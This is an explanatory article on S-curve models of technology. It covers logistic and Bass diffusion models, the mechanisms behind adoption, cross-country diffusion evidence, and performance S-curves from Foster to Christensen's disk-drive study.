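# S-curve models of technology: adoption, diminishing returns, and Carlota Perez's installation and deployment periods

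## What S-curves describe and how they are written

An S-curve is a graph of something that grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again until it levels off. Economists, engineers and business writers use S-curves to describe how a technology spreads, how it improves and how it changes an economy. Carlota Perez, an economist who studies the history of technology, used the same shape in a broader theory of how societies absorb families of inventions, such as those around the railway or the computer. People now apply these ideas to artificial intelligence (AI) when they argue about how fast firms will adopt it, whether investment in it is a bubble, and whether AI systems will stop improving. These are separate questions, and an S-curve that fits the data on one is weak evidence about the others.

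Colour television adoption in the United States followed an S-curve. In 1960 fewer than 10% of American families owned a colour set, according to MacSurfer's *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph*. The share then climbed from about 10% to 90% of households in 19 years. Only about one household in ten was then left to buy a set, so the line had to flatten. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) took the 19-year figure from an Our World in Data chart. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) joins census surveys, economic histories and market research into single lines, so a small kink in a line may only mark a change of source, but a rise of 80 percentage points is too large for that to matter much.

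### Adoption, performance and economic effect

The television figures measure adoption, also called diffusion, which is the spread of a technology among the people or firms that could use it. Writers also draw S-curves of a technology's performance, such as its speed or cost, and of its effect on what an economy produces. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) lists logistic curves, the standard kind of S-curve, that researchers have fitted to the spread of canals, railways and airlines, to the density of Intel's chips, and to American energy production and consumption. These curves have the same shape, but they measure different quantities, and the reasons those quantities might level off also differ.

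Hybrid corn illustrates the difference between adoption, performance and economic effect. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing selected parent lines, and American farmers began planting it in the 1930s in place of older, open-pollinated varieties. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic adoption curves to the use of hybrid seed in each state and in smaller farming districts. How well a hybrid plant survives a hot summer compared with an older variety is a measure of performance. The national corn yield per acre is closer to the economic effect.

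Adoption, performance and yield did not move together. The economists Meyers and Rhode describe hybrid seed quickly replacing the older varieties, while American corn yields kept rising over the rest of the twentieth century, even after adoption had levelled off. Hybrid seed was not the only cause of that rise. Farmers also used more fertiliser and breeders kept releasing better hybrids, so the yield curve is not just a delayed adoption curve. Performance also differed from adoption. Meyers and Rhode found that hybrids grown in Iowa between 1928 and 1942 tolerated heat better than open-pollinated corn, but found no such advantage in other states.

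Adoption can also rise while performance gets worse, so rising adoption doesn't show that a technology is improving. *Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) reports that the cost of nuclear power in France went up as the country built more plants, partly because of stricter safety requirements.

Another reason to distinguish adoption from performance is that only adoption has a ceiling by definition. A share of households cannot pass 100%, and the actual ceiling may be lower, so saying that adoption will eventually level off is close to a truism. Physics or economics may also limit performance measures such as corn per acre or computation per dollar, but anyone who predicts that they will level off has to argue for it.

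Even the share of users doesn't show how much each one uses. A household that watches television for an hour a week counts the same as one that leaves the set on all day. Economists call the number of users the extensive margin and the amount each one uses the intensive margin. The intensive margin can keep growing long after the extensive margin has stopped. Shares and amounts can also move in opposite directions. In China, as Kleidon and colleagues show, total electricity generation rose from just over 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2000 to more than 10,000 in 2024. Fossil-fuel generation grew over that period, but its share shrank because wind and solar power grew faster.

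### The logistic equation

The mathematics starts from exponential growth. If the number of users $N$ grows in proportion to itself, then $dN/dt = rN$, and $N$ rises without limit. The logistic equation adds a brake:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $dN/dt$ is the number of new users per unit of time, $N$ is the number of users so far, and $K$ is the ceiling at which growth stops. $r$ is the proportional rate at which $N$ would grow with nearly the whole market still open. If $r = 0.5$ a year, $N$ at first doubles about every 1.4 years. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, which is close to 1 when there are few users and reaches 0 at $N = K$.

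To solve the equation, put everything that contains $N$ on one side and split the fraction in two:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{K-N}\right)dN = r\,dt$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$\ln\frac{N}{K-N} = r(t-t_0)$$

where $t_0$, the constant of integration, is the date at which $N$ is exactly half of $K$. Solving for $N$ gives the logistic curve:

$$N(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

The height $K$, speed $r$ and date $t_0$ therefore determine the whole curve. This appealed to Griliches because it let him reduce the differences between farming areas to differences in three parameters, which he called origins, slopes and ceilings. His origin was the date at which an area reached 10%, which places the curve in time as $t_0$ does. Some parts of Iowa had hybrid seed on 10% of their corn land by 1936, while some parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948.

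The logarithm in the derivation helps check whether growth is logistic. The ratio of adopters to remaining potential adopters, $N/(K-N)$, grows exponentially throughout a logistic curve. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line with slope $r$, which is much easier to judge by eye than a bend. Kleidon and colleagues plotted the ratio of wind and solar power to all other electricity generation this way for 2000 to 2024, and describe the growth as logistic in Germany, the EU, the United States, China, India and the world. Because they set $K$ equal to all electricity, the lines are evidence about the shape of the growth so far under that assumed ceiling, but cannot show that wind and solar power will ever reach it.

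### A worked example

Take $r = 0.5$ a year and ask how long the rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes. At 10% there is one user for every nine people who could still adopt, so the ratio $N/(K-N)$ is 1/9. At 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as large. The ratio grows by a factor of $e^{rt}$ in $t$ years, so

$$t=\frac{\ln 81}{r}=\frac{4.394}{0.5}\approx 8.8\ \text{years}$$

The climb from 1% to 10% takes another 4.8 years, and so does the climb from 90% to 99%, because the curve is symmetrical about its midpoint. The table shows this curve next to an exponential with the same $r$ and starting level.

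| Years from midpoint | Logistic (% of ceiling) | Exponential from the same start (%) | Logistic growth at that moment (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| −6 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| −4 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| −2 | 26.9 | 36.1 | 9.8 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 12.5 |
| +2 | 73.1 | 267 | 9.8 |
| +4 | 88.1 | 726 | 5.2 |

After two years, the logistic and exponential curves are less than 0.2 points apart. When $N$ is small, $N/K$ is nearly zero, so the bracket $(1 - N/K)$ is nearly 1 and the equation is almost exactly $dN/dt = rN$. At 5% of the ceiling, the bracket reduces the growth rate by only 5%. By the midpoint it reduces the rate by half, and the exponential curve is nearly twice as high as the logistic curve.

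The last column peaks at the midpoint because growth per year, $rN - rN^2/K$, is a downward-opening parabola in $N$ that equals zero at $N=0$ and at $N=K$. Its top lies halfway between them, at $N=K/2$. This is the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, at $rK/4$. Percentage growth, which equals $r(1-N/K)$, instead falls from the start. On a logistic curve, a technology below half its ceiling therefore has a falling percentage growth rate and a record number of new users in the same year.

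The same formula can be used to calculate a growth rate from a duration. If colour television followed a logistic curve with every household as its ceiling, taking 19 years to go from 10% to 90% implies an $r$ of about 0.23 a year, with adoption doubling every three years at the start. Tech Brew gives 74 years for the car, which implies an $r$ of about 0.06 and a doubling every twelve years. But the formula needs percentages of the ceiling, and these are percentages of households. P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time*, a wiki page whose figures deserve some caution, reports that car ownership peaked at 92% of households in 1993. If the ceiling is 92%, then 90% of households is almost the end of the curve, and the estimate of $r$ for the car rises by a third, to about 0.08. The same page reports that landline telephones peaked at 95% in 2002. The logistic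 equation cannot describe their later decline, since a logistic curve that starts below its ceiling never falls.

The 10% and 90% marks are a convention, because the curve has no point where growth abruptly changes from slow to fast. Another common method is to draw the tangent at the midpoint and use the dates at which it crosses zero and the ceiling. That puts the boundaries at about 12% and 88%, and with $r=0.5$ the fast phase lasts 8 years instead of 8.8. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about whether a technology has "taken off".

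Some S-curves are lopsided. One is the Gompertz curve, $dN/dt = rN\ln(K/N)$, in which the logarithm slows growth as $N$ nears the ceiling $K$. It began as a model of human mortality, and *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for forecasts of humanoid robots. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) notes that its inflection point comes earlier than the logistic curve's. The inflection is at $K/e$, about 37% of the ceiling, and the curve then approaches the ceiling slowly.

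### Where the idea came from

The logistic curve began as a model of population. Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, published it in a note in 1838 after reading Thomas Malthus on unchecked population growth. He wanted an equation in which growth slows as people use up the available resources. He named the curve a few years later. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920 and applied it to the population of the United States. Ecologists still call the curve's upper limit, $K$, the carrying capacity.

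The application to inventions has a separate origin. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that Everett Rogers, the best-known writer on diffusion, traced research on the subject to the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde. In *The Laws of Imitation* (1890), Tarde described the shape in words: a new desire or belief first struggles against old habits, then spreads quickly by imitation, and finally slows as it meets rivals, some of them created by its own success. He therefore warned statisticians against assuming that railway travel and telegraph use in France would keep growing as they had.

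Rogers gave the idea its modern form in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. He divided people by how early they adopt: innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. In his account, the curve turns upward once adoption reaches a critical mass. Researchers now see Rogers's curve in quite different settings. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) fits a logistic curve to simulated adoption of a social convention and identifies it with Rogers's. But the horizontal axis in that fit is the size of a committed minority, while Rogers's is time. That curve shows how many committed people a convention needs before it spreads, but not when it will spread.

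Perez's theory, unlike these curves, is a historical account of phases: an installation period in which finance leads, a crash and a time of institutional change, and then a deployment period in which the technology spreads through the whole economy. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* credits her with using logistic curves to model Kondratiev cycles, which are supposed waves of boom and slump that last about half a century. "Model" is too strong a word, because *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) uses the S-curve as an illustration and does not estimate an $r$ or a $K$ from data. Even a logistic curve that fit miles of railway or numbers of internet users very well would not test her account, because its main claims are about investors, crises and governments, which do not appear in the equation.

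## Why adoption speeds up and then stops

The logistic equation describes how quickly users accumulate, but not why they adopt. Several explanations lead to the same curve. People may learn about a technology from existing users, they may all know about it from the start but wait until it is cheap enough, or they may have little use for it until enough other people have it. The differences matter to anyone who wants to speed up adoption, because publicity will not do much if people are waiting for a lower price, nor will a subsidy if they have never heard of the product.

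### Contagion

Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes the epidemic model as the most common explanation of the S-curve. In this model, people hold back because they don't know what the technology does or how to use it, and they learn this from existing users, so adoption spreads like a disease.

Suppose every user talks to 10 potential adopters a year, and one in 20 conversations with a non-user leads to an adoption. When hardly anyone has the technology, each user brings in half a new user a year. Once half of the potential adopters have it, half of those conversations are with people who already own it, so each user brings in only a quarter of a new user. With $N$ users and a ceiling of $K$, the number of new users a year is

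$$N\times 10\times\frac{1}{20}\times\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

which is the logistic equation with $r = 0.5$. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to spread the word, and slow at the end because users mostly meet each other.

This arithmetic assumes that people mix at random. But farmers talk mostly to nearby farmers, so word of mouth can persuade all the potential adopters in one district before it reaches the next. The national curve is then the sum of local curves with different starting dates.

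People can also copy one another without exchanging much information. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) describes "information cascades", in which early adopters spend time experimenting with competing alternatives and later adopters copy their choice. Adoption starts slowly because the early adopters are still experimenting. Since later adopters don't repeat the experiments, they can all copy a poor choice.

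### Falling costs and different buyers

Adoption can follow an S-curve even if adopters don't influence one another. In the probit model, which Geroski treats as the main alternative to the epidemic model, potential adopters adopt at different times because they differ from one another. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) lists size, ownership, workforce skills and output growth among the differences between firms that matter.

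The simplest case is a product whose price falls steadily while incomes follow a bell-shaped distribution. At first only the few richest households can afford it. Once the price is low enough for middle-income households, which are the most numerous, each further cut adds many buyers. In the end only a few poor households are left without the product.

This mechanism can produce exactly the same equation as contagion. Let $W$ be the most that a household would pay, and suppose that $\ln W$ has a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve slightly heavier in the tails than the normal one, with centre $\mu$ and spread $s$. Let the price start at $P_0$ and fall at a continuous rate $g$, so that it equals $P_0e^{-gt}$ after $t$ years. The share of households that have adopted is the share whose $W$ exceeds the price:

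$$F(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g/s)(t-t_0)}},\qquad t_0=\frac{\ln P_0-\mu}{g}$$

This is a logistic curve with $r = g/s$. If $s$ is 0.3, a household at the 90th percentile would pay a little under twice as much as the median household. If the price also falls at 15% a year, $r$ is 0.5, which gives the same curve as when users persuade one listener in 20.

The ceiling here depends on the price, though. When the price stops falling, adoption stops, even if many households still don't have the product, and a later price cut would start it again. If adoption spread by contagion, it would continue at a constant price until it had reached everyone who could be persuaded.

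### Network effects and increasing returns

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows. A telephone, for example, is useless to its only owner. Suppose 100 identical firms can each join a messaging system for $200 a year and gain $10 a year from each other firm they can reach on it. If fewer than 20 other firms are connected, membership costs more than it is worth, so no firm joins and existing members leave. If more than 20 are connected, every outsider gains by joining. A system that starts with 10 firms therefore loses them, while one that starts with 30 can grow to 100. If firms take time to respond and their costs differ somewhat, the growth from 30 to 100 follows an S-curve.

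Adoption can also reinforce itself by lowering costs. RMI's *Harnessing the Power of S-Curves* lists learning curves and economies of scale among the feedbacks that produce the S-curve. A learning curve describes how unit cost falls as accumulated production grows. The price in the household example above fell regardless of how many people bought, but with a learning curve it falls because people buy, so an early purchase makes the next one more likely even if the two buyers never meet.

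Earlier adoption can also slow later adoption. Fink and colleagues describe "stock" models, in which the benefit of adopting shrinks as more competitors adopt. The first brewery with a cheaper process can undercut its rivals, but the twentieth only catches up with them. In "order" models, early adopters gain an advantage, so firms choose their timing strategically. In another theory, users at first make a technology more acceptable but later compete for limited resources, which caps its spread.

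### Telling the mechanisms apart

A national adoption curve is not enough to identify which mechanism is at work, because contagion and falling prices both give the same formula with the same $r$. Telling them apart requires the adoption dates of individual people or firms, a record of prices, and some knowledge of who was in contact with whom. At that level of detail, the mechanisms in their pure forms lead to different predictions.

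| Mechanism | Why growth is slow at first | After a sudden price cut | If only a handful adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Few people know about the technology | Little changes | Adoption spreads from them |
| Falling cost | Few people find it worth the price | Adoption jumps, then stops | Nobody follows until the price falls |
| Network effects | Too few other people have it | Some join, perhaps enough to start self-sustaining growth | They may give up |

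In real data, it is usually hard to tell whether one adopter influenced another. A farmer who adopts a year after his neighbour may have copied him, or the two may have similar soil and incomes. The most convincing test would be to give the technology to randomly chosen people and track whether their contacts adopt it.

Comparisons between products offer weaker evidence. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) cites work by Van den Bulte in which price helped explain why some consumer durables spread faster than others. That fits the falling-cost mechanism, but it doesn't exclude contagion, because a cheaper product is also easier to recommend. The article also criticizes earlier studies for treating products as fixed while they spread. A phone that improves each year meets more people's thresholds for adoption even if its price stays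 the same.

### The Bass model

Contagion alone cannot explain the first user. If $N$ is zero, nobody can spread the word, and the logistic equation gives zero growth forever. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, addressed this problem in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which was published with the words of its title in the wrong order.

Let $F(t)$ be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time $t$, and let $f(t)$ be the rate at which that share is growing. Bass assumed that

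$$\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}=p+qF(t)$$

The left-hand side is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that someone who has not yet adopted will do so. The coefficient of innovation, $p$, is the part of that chance that does not depend on other buyers. It covers advertising as well as personal curiosity, which is why *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, also calls it the coefficient of external influence. The coefficient of imitation, $q$, measures how much the chance rises as others adopt. With $p = 0$, the equation is the logistic one. With $q = 0$, the curve is not S-shaped, because new adoptions start at their peak and then decline.

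Multiplying both sides by $1-F$ gives the speed of adoption:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F)$$

This is a downward-opening parabola in $F$, with its top at

$$F^*=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{p}{2q}$$

To find when the top comes, separate the variables, as in the solution of the logistic equation, and start from $F = 0$. The result is

$$\frac{p+qF}{p(1-F)}=e^{(p+q)t}$$

Putting $F^*$ into the left-hand side reduces it to $q/p$, so the peak falls at

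$$t^*=\frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}$$

With $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$ a year, new adoptions peak after $\ln(12.67)/0.41 \approx 6.2$ years, when about 46% of eventual adopters have adopted. The table divides new adoptions into those due to $p$ and those due to $q$.

| Year | Adopted so far (%) | New adoptions from $p$ (points a year) | New adoptions from $q$ (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
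| 2 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 65.2 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 81.3 | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 90.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Imitation overtakes independent adoption just before the end of the second year, but some people still adopt independently in year 12. Independent adopters make up about 21% of all adopters over the product's life. Everett Rogers's "innovators" are a different group. He divided a bell curve of adoption times at round numbers of standard deviations, which makes innovators the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early and late majorities 34% each, and laggards the last 16%. Because Rogers fixed these percentages in advance, every market has 16% laggards by definition. It is more useful to ask what the people in each group have in common.

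The value of $p$ has a large effect on timing. The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for $p$ and between 0.38 and 0.53 for $q$, so the worked example has an unusually high $p$ and a low $q$. Lowering $p$ to 0.0007 while keeping $q$ at 0.38 moves the peak from year 6 to between years 16 and 17. A product that seems to be failing for its first decade can therefore have the same $q$ as one that took off immediately.

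Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and reported that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. The data were historical, so the test was easier than a real forecast. The model also counts only first purchases, while a durable product's sales eventually include many replacements. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, nevertheless calls the model an empirical generalisation because the pattern has recurred across many products and countries.

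That record supports the curve more than it supports imitation. In the falling-price example, the hazard rate is exactly $0.5F$. An analyst who fitted the Bass model to those sales would find $p = 0$ and $q = 0.5$, and might conclude that imitation was strong even though no buyer had copied another. So $q$ measures how the hazard rate rises with adoption, whatever the cause.

### Profit on farms and in factories

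In his work on hybrid corn, Griliches dealt with this problem by looking for economic reasons why the curves' origins, slopes and ceilings differed from place to place. According to a wiki summary of Griliches, the fitted curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the data ($R^2 \geq 0.98$).

Adoption started late in some areas largely because suitable seed was not yet available. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each area, and seed producers had to decide to sell there. Griliches traced differences in origins to these delays, and the delays to how profitable each area was for seed producers. For years, farmers in Alabama had little suitable seed to buy, so they did not start later than farmers in Iowa simply because they were slower to hear about hybrid corn. Griliches attributed the differences in slopes and ceilings, at least in part, to how much farmers stood to gain by switching.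 *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (Griliches, 1960) gives the same explanation for the geographic differences in use.

Profitability explained why one district's curve was steeper than another's, but not why each district had an S-curve. Looking back on the study, Griliches described time in his logistic curves as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rose with time and the model did not explain why. A farmer who waited might have been waiting for information or for seed that suited his land, and a logistic curve could fit either case. Griliches found the shape unsurprising and pointed to similar patterns for combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters, and for doctors' use of new drugs.

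Edwin Mansfield, an American economist, took a similar approach to industry in 1961. According to Fink and colleagues, he studied twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Most of them required a large investment in new equipment before a firm saved any money, whereas a farmer could try a new seed on one field. Mansfield found that a firm was more likely to adopt an innovation if many other firms already used it, if it was more profitable, and if it required a smaller investment.

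The effect of profit and investment fits the threshold explanation. The effect of other firms fits contagion, but it could also come from competition, since a steelmaker whose rivals have cut their costs has a reason to adopt even if it learns nothing from them.

### One technology replacing another

Adoption often means that people give something else up. In 1972 Fisher and Pry proposed a substitution model, which *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) summarises as an S-curve for new technologies replacing old ones. It needs no assumptions about contagion or thresholds. Suppose that sales of the old technology grow at a constant rate $a$ and sales of the new one at a higher constant rate $b$. The ratio of new to old sales then grows exponentially at the rate $b-a$. If $x$ is the new technology's share of the market, that ratio is $x/(1-x)$, and so

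$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=(b-a)(t-t_0)$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which the two have equal shares. The quantity on the left is the log-odds of the new technology's share. Plotted against time, it gives the straight line that marks logistic growth, here with a slope equal to the difference between the two growth rates. This holds even if the market as a whole is growing or shrinking.

If a new technology rises from 5% to 10% of the market in two years, its log-odds rise from −2.94 to −2.20, about 0.37 a year. At that rate it needs another 5.9 years to reach 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and 5.9 more to reach 90%. The forecast depends on the difference between the old and new technologies' growth rates staying constant and on there being no other competitor.

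The 2017 article notes, following the economist Stan Metcalfe, that simple S-curves belong to the two-technology case. With three or more competitors, a technology's share rises only while it is growing faster than the market average. Suppose an old technology has 98% of the market and no growth, a second has 1.9% and grows at 30% a year, and a third has 0.1% and grows at 60%. The second technology's share rises to 16% in year 8, which looks like the start of an S-curve. But the third keeps raising the market's average growth rate, so the second peaks at 23% between years 11 and 12 and has less than 5% by year 20. Its share fell because a better competitor arrived before it had replaced the old technology, not because it had a fault or ran short of buyers.

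### Measuring how much people use

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, tested the logistic curve on a much larger scale than Griliches or Mansfield had. They collected data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. Many of the measures were amounts per person, such as passenger-kilometres flown, which reflect both how many people adopted a technology and how much each adopter used it. They fitted a logistic curve to each of 5,700 technology-country pairs and judged the fit poor for 3,507.

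The logistic fit failed in several ways. A curve could not be estimated for 23% of the pairs, probably because the data had too little curvature. Other fitted curves started too early. Television in Sweden grew fast from the beginning of the data and then slowed, so the fit added a slow early phase that stretched too far into the past. For 210 pairs, the fitted curve reached 1% of its ceiling before the technology was invented. In Tanzania, cars per person fell because the population grew faster than the number of cars.

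Of the 3,507 failures, Comin and colleagues counted 1,171 pairs because they judged that the measure, such as electricity or card payments per person, had no fixed ceiling for a logistic curve to approach. The lack of a ceiling is a good reason to doubt long-range logistic forecasts of those measures, but it does not show that the curve failed to fit the data. Without those pairs, there are 2,336 failures, or 41% of all pairs. The share of farmland planted with modern crop varieties, which measures only the extensive margin, did follow a rough S-curve.

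Their results also weaken the evidence from Griliches's high $R^2$. Of the curves Comin and colleagues could estimate, 92% had an $R^2$ above 0.90, including many they later rejected. They explain that any two series that rise over time will match closely on this measure. An $R^2$ of 0.98 for hybrid corn therefore shows that the logistic followed the rise, but is only weak evidence that it was the right curve.

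Another group consisted of technologies that had lost out to newer ones. For 17 technologies, including sailing ships, cheques, and steel from Bessemer and open-hearth furnaces, the fitted curve went down instead of up in at least half of the countries. Comin and colleagues did not treat such replacement as a failure of the logistic, since a product can follow an S-curve upwards before a successor displaces it. But nobody could have predicted the later decline from the upward part of the curve. War can also end growth abruptly. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, could not fit Japan's merchant shipping well because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole fleet.

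### Late adoption and light use

If the amount of use has no fixed ceiling, researchers need another way to compare countries. Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. In their model, a country gains a lot from the first few versions of a technology and less from each later one, so growth in use gradually slows. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates best match the later shape of each country's curve and are not records of the first ship to arrive.

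Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The 2008 version gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35, but the method is uncertain. Only 836 of the 1,278 technology-country pairs with enough data gave plausible and precise estimates, and in 394 cases the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention. By these estimates, half of the countries took about a century to adopt steam and motor ships, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet.

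On average, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. Part of this acceleration may arise because the data end in 2003. Fink and colleagues date the internet to 1983, so no country could show an internet lag much longer than 20 years. The end date is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, because Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies invented before 1950, which had far more time for long lags to appear.

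Countries that get a technology early do not necessarily use it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged while the intensity of use diverged. They attribute much of the widening of the income gap in the nineteenth century to late adoption, and much of its widening in the twentieth to differences in intensity. In Fink and colleagues' larger and newer data set, developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies.

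Mobile phones may have overtaken the fixed telephone before it had spread fully. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use fixed telephones at about 28% of the intensity of advanced economies, but 4G mobile networks at 135%. They take this as evidence of leapfrogging, in which poorer countries skip fixed lines and go straight to mobile phones. The 4G figure is weak support for this, because the data count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they own a phone. Their estimate for mobile phones themselves is only about 43%.

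### The case for a common shape

Recent work has revived the idea that technologies share one S-shape. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found their curves "remarkably universal". The common shape was a Bertalanffy–Richards curve rather than a logistic one, with an extra parameter that lets the slow start and slow finish differ in length. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), the thesis from which the paper came, reports that this curve explains nearly 95% of the variance across technologies.

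This contradicts Comin and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Wagenvoort's data cleaning removed the decline phase and required each series to cover a complete S-curve. So the finding is that technologies that complete an S-curve tend to follow similar curves. It doesn't show how many technologies start to grow but never complete the curve, and those that lost to a competitor halfway up are the most likely to be missing from the data.

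Studies differ on whether wind and solar power follow an S-curve. The log-odds lines that Kleidon and colleagues drew for 2000 to 2024 suggested logistic growth. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) finds instead that after growth first peaks, countries enter a long period of steady expansion with bursts of acceleration and deceleration. In tests on past data, measures based on these phases predicted growth better than fitted S-curves did. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are better treated as empirical regularities than as causal mechanisms, partly because politics affects these transitions. A government can slow the building of wind farms by ending a subsidy, even when capacity is well below any ceiling, and can speed it up again with a new subsidy.

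## Why improvement slows and how a successor restarts it

The best-known version of the performance S-curve comes from *Innovation* (1986) by Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into developing it, such as research spending. At first, engineers spend much of that effort on failed experiments and on learning how the technology works, so performance barely rises. Once they understand it, the same effort brings large gains. The gains shrink again as the technology nears a limit set by physics or by its basic design. The book's subtitle, *The Attacker's Advantage*, refers to newcomers who are already working on the next technology by then.

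Other writers put calendar time on the horizontal axis. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, for example, describe the theory as a plot of maximum performance over time. This can change the shape. Suppose that performance, as a percentage of its limit, depends on total research spending $E$, in millions of dollars:

$$P(E)=\frac{100}{1+e^{-(E-50)/10}}$$

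Suppose a technology reaches 50% of its performance limit in year 10 and 99% in year 20 when its developers spend $5 million a year. If they move most of their engineers to a rival technology in year 10 and spend only $1 million a year after that, it reaches only 73% in year 20. On a plot against time, the curve bends sharply in year 10, as if the technology were close to its limit, although each dollar still buys as much improvement as before. If the budget grows instead, performance can keep rising steadily even as each dollar buys less improvement. AI scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it, also describe improvement in terms of an input instead of time.

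### Why each further gain costs more

One reason for diminishing returns is a physical limit. Engineers rate lamps in lumens per watt, the amount of visible light for each unit of power. No lamp can exceed 683 lumens per watt, even if it turns all its electricity into the green light to which the eye is most sensitive. The incandescent bulb has a much lower limit because its tungsten filament melts at about 3,400°C, and at any temperature below that it gives off most of its energy as heat. This lower limit comes from the hot filament, so a lamp without one can avoid it.

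Returns can also diminish a long way from any physical limit, because the easy improvements come first. Suppose engineers try designs at random, each as likely to be good as any other. The tenth design has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. The expected number of record-setting designs in $n$ trials is

$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\approx \ln n+0.58$$

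This gives about 2.9 records in 10 trials, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. Real engineers do better because they learn from their failures, but they can also run out of promising ideas. Sood and colleagues cite the related theory of "recombinant exhaustion", in which engineers have already tried the most useful combinations of a technology's parts.

A slow component can also hold a technology back. If a computer spends 80% of its time calculating and 20% waiting for its disk, a processor that is ten times as fast makes the whole job only 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast processor would make it only five times as fast. Unlike a physical limit, this bottleneck can be removed with a faster disk. Improving one part can also create a reason to improve another. Sood and colleagues give the example of high-speed steel, which made better cutting tools and so led engineers to develop sturdier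 machines to drive them.

Improvement on one measure sometimes slows because buyers start to care about another. Makers of cathode-ray tube (CRT) monitors competed mainly on screen resolution until liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) offered a much thinner screen. Once a CRT maker has to spend money making its monitors more compact, it has less left for resolution, and a chart of resolution will show a slowdown even if the tubes could still have become sharper.

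### Disk drives

Foster's curve appealed to managers because it seemed they could use its flattening to decide when to switch technologies. Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, examined this use of the curve in a two-part study of the disk drive industry, which concludes with *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992). In the first part, he looked at components, such as the heads that read and write data. Some firms got far more performance out of an old component technology than others did, so its curve flattened at different points for different firms. Christensen also noticed that a forecast of maturity could be self-fulfilling, because a firm that expects a technology to stop improving stops investing in it.

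His second part dealt with architectural innovation, in which designers rearrange components into a different kind of product, such as a smaller drive. Newcomers had the attacker's advantage here, while established firms did better in components. The usual diagram of two crossing S-curves describes architectural innovation poorly because it compares the old and new products on a single measure. Early 5.25-inch drives held less data than the 8-inch drives that minicomputer makers bought, but they fitted into desktop computers. Comparing capacity alone makes the smaller drives look inferior and leaves out that their customers could not use the larger ones.

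### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Other researchers questioned whether performance follows a smooth S. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies from four markets, Sood and Tellis found long periods without improvement followed by sudden jumps. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A manager who mistook the flat stretch for the top of an S-curve would have abandoned gas discharge too early.

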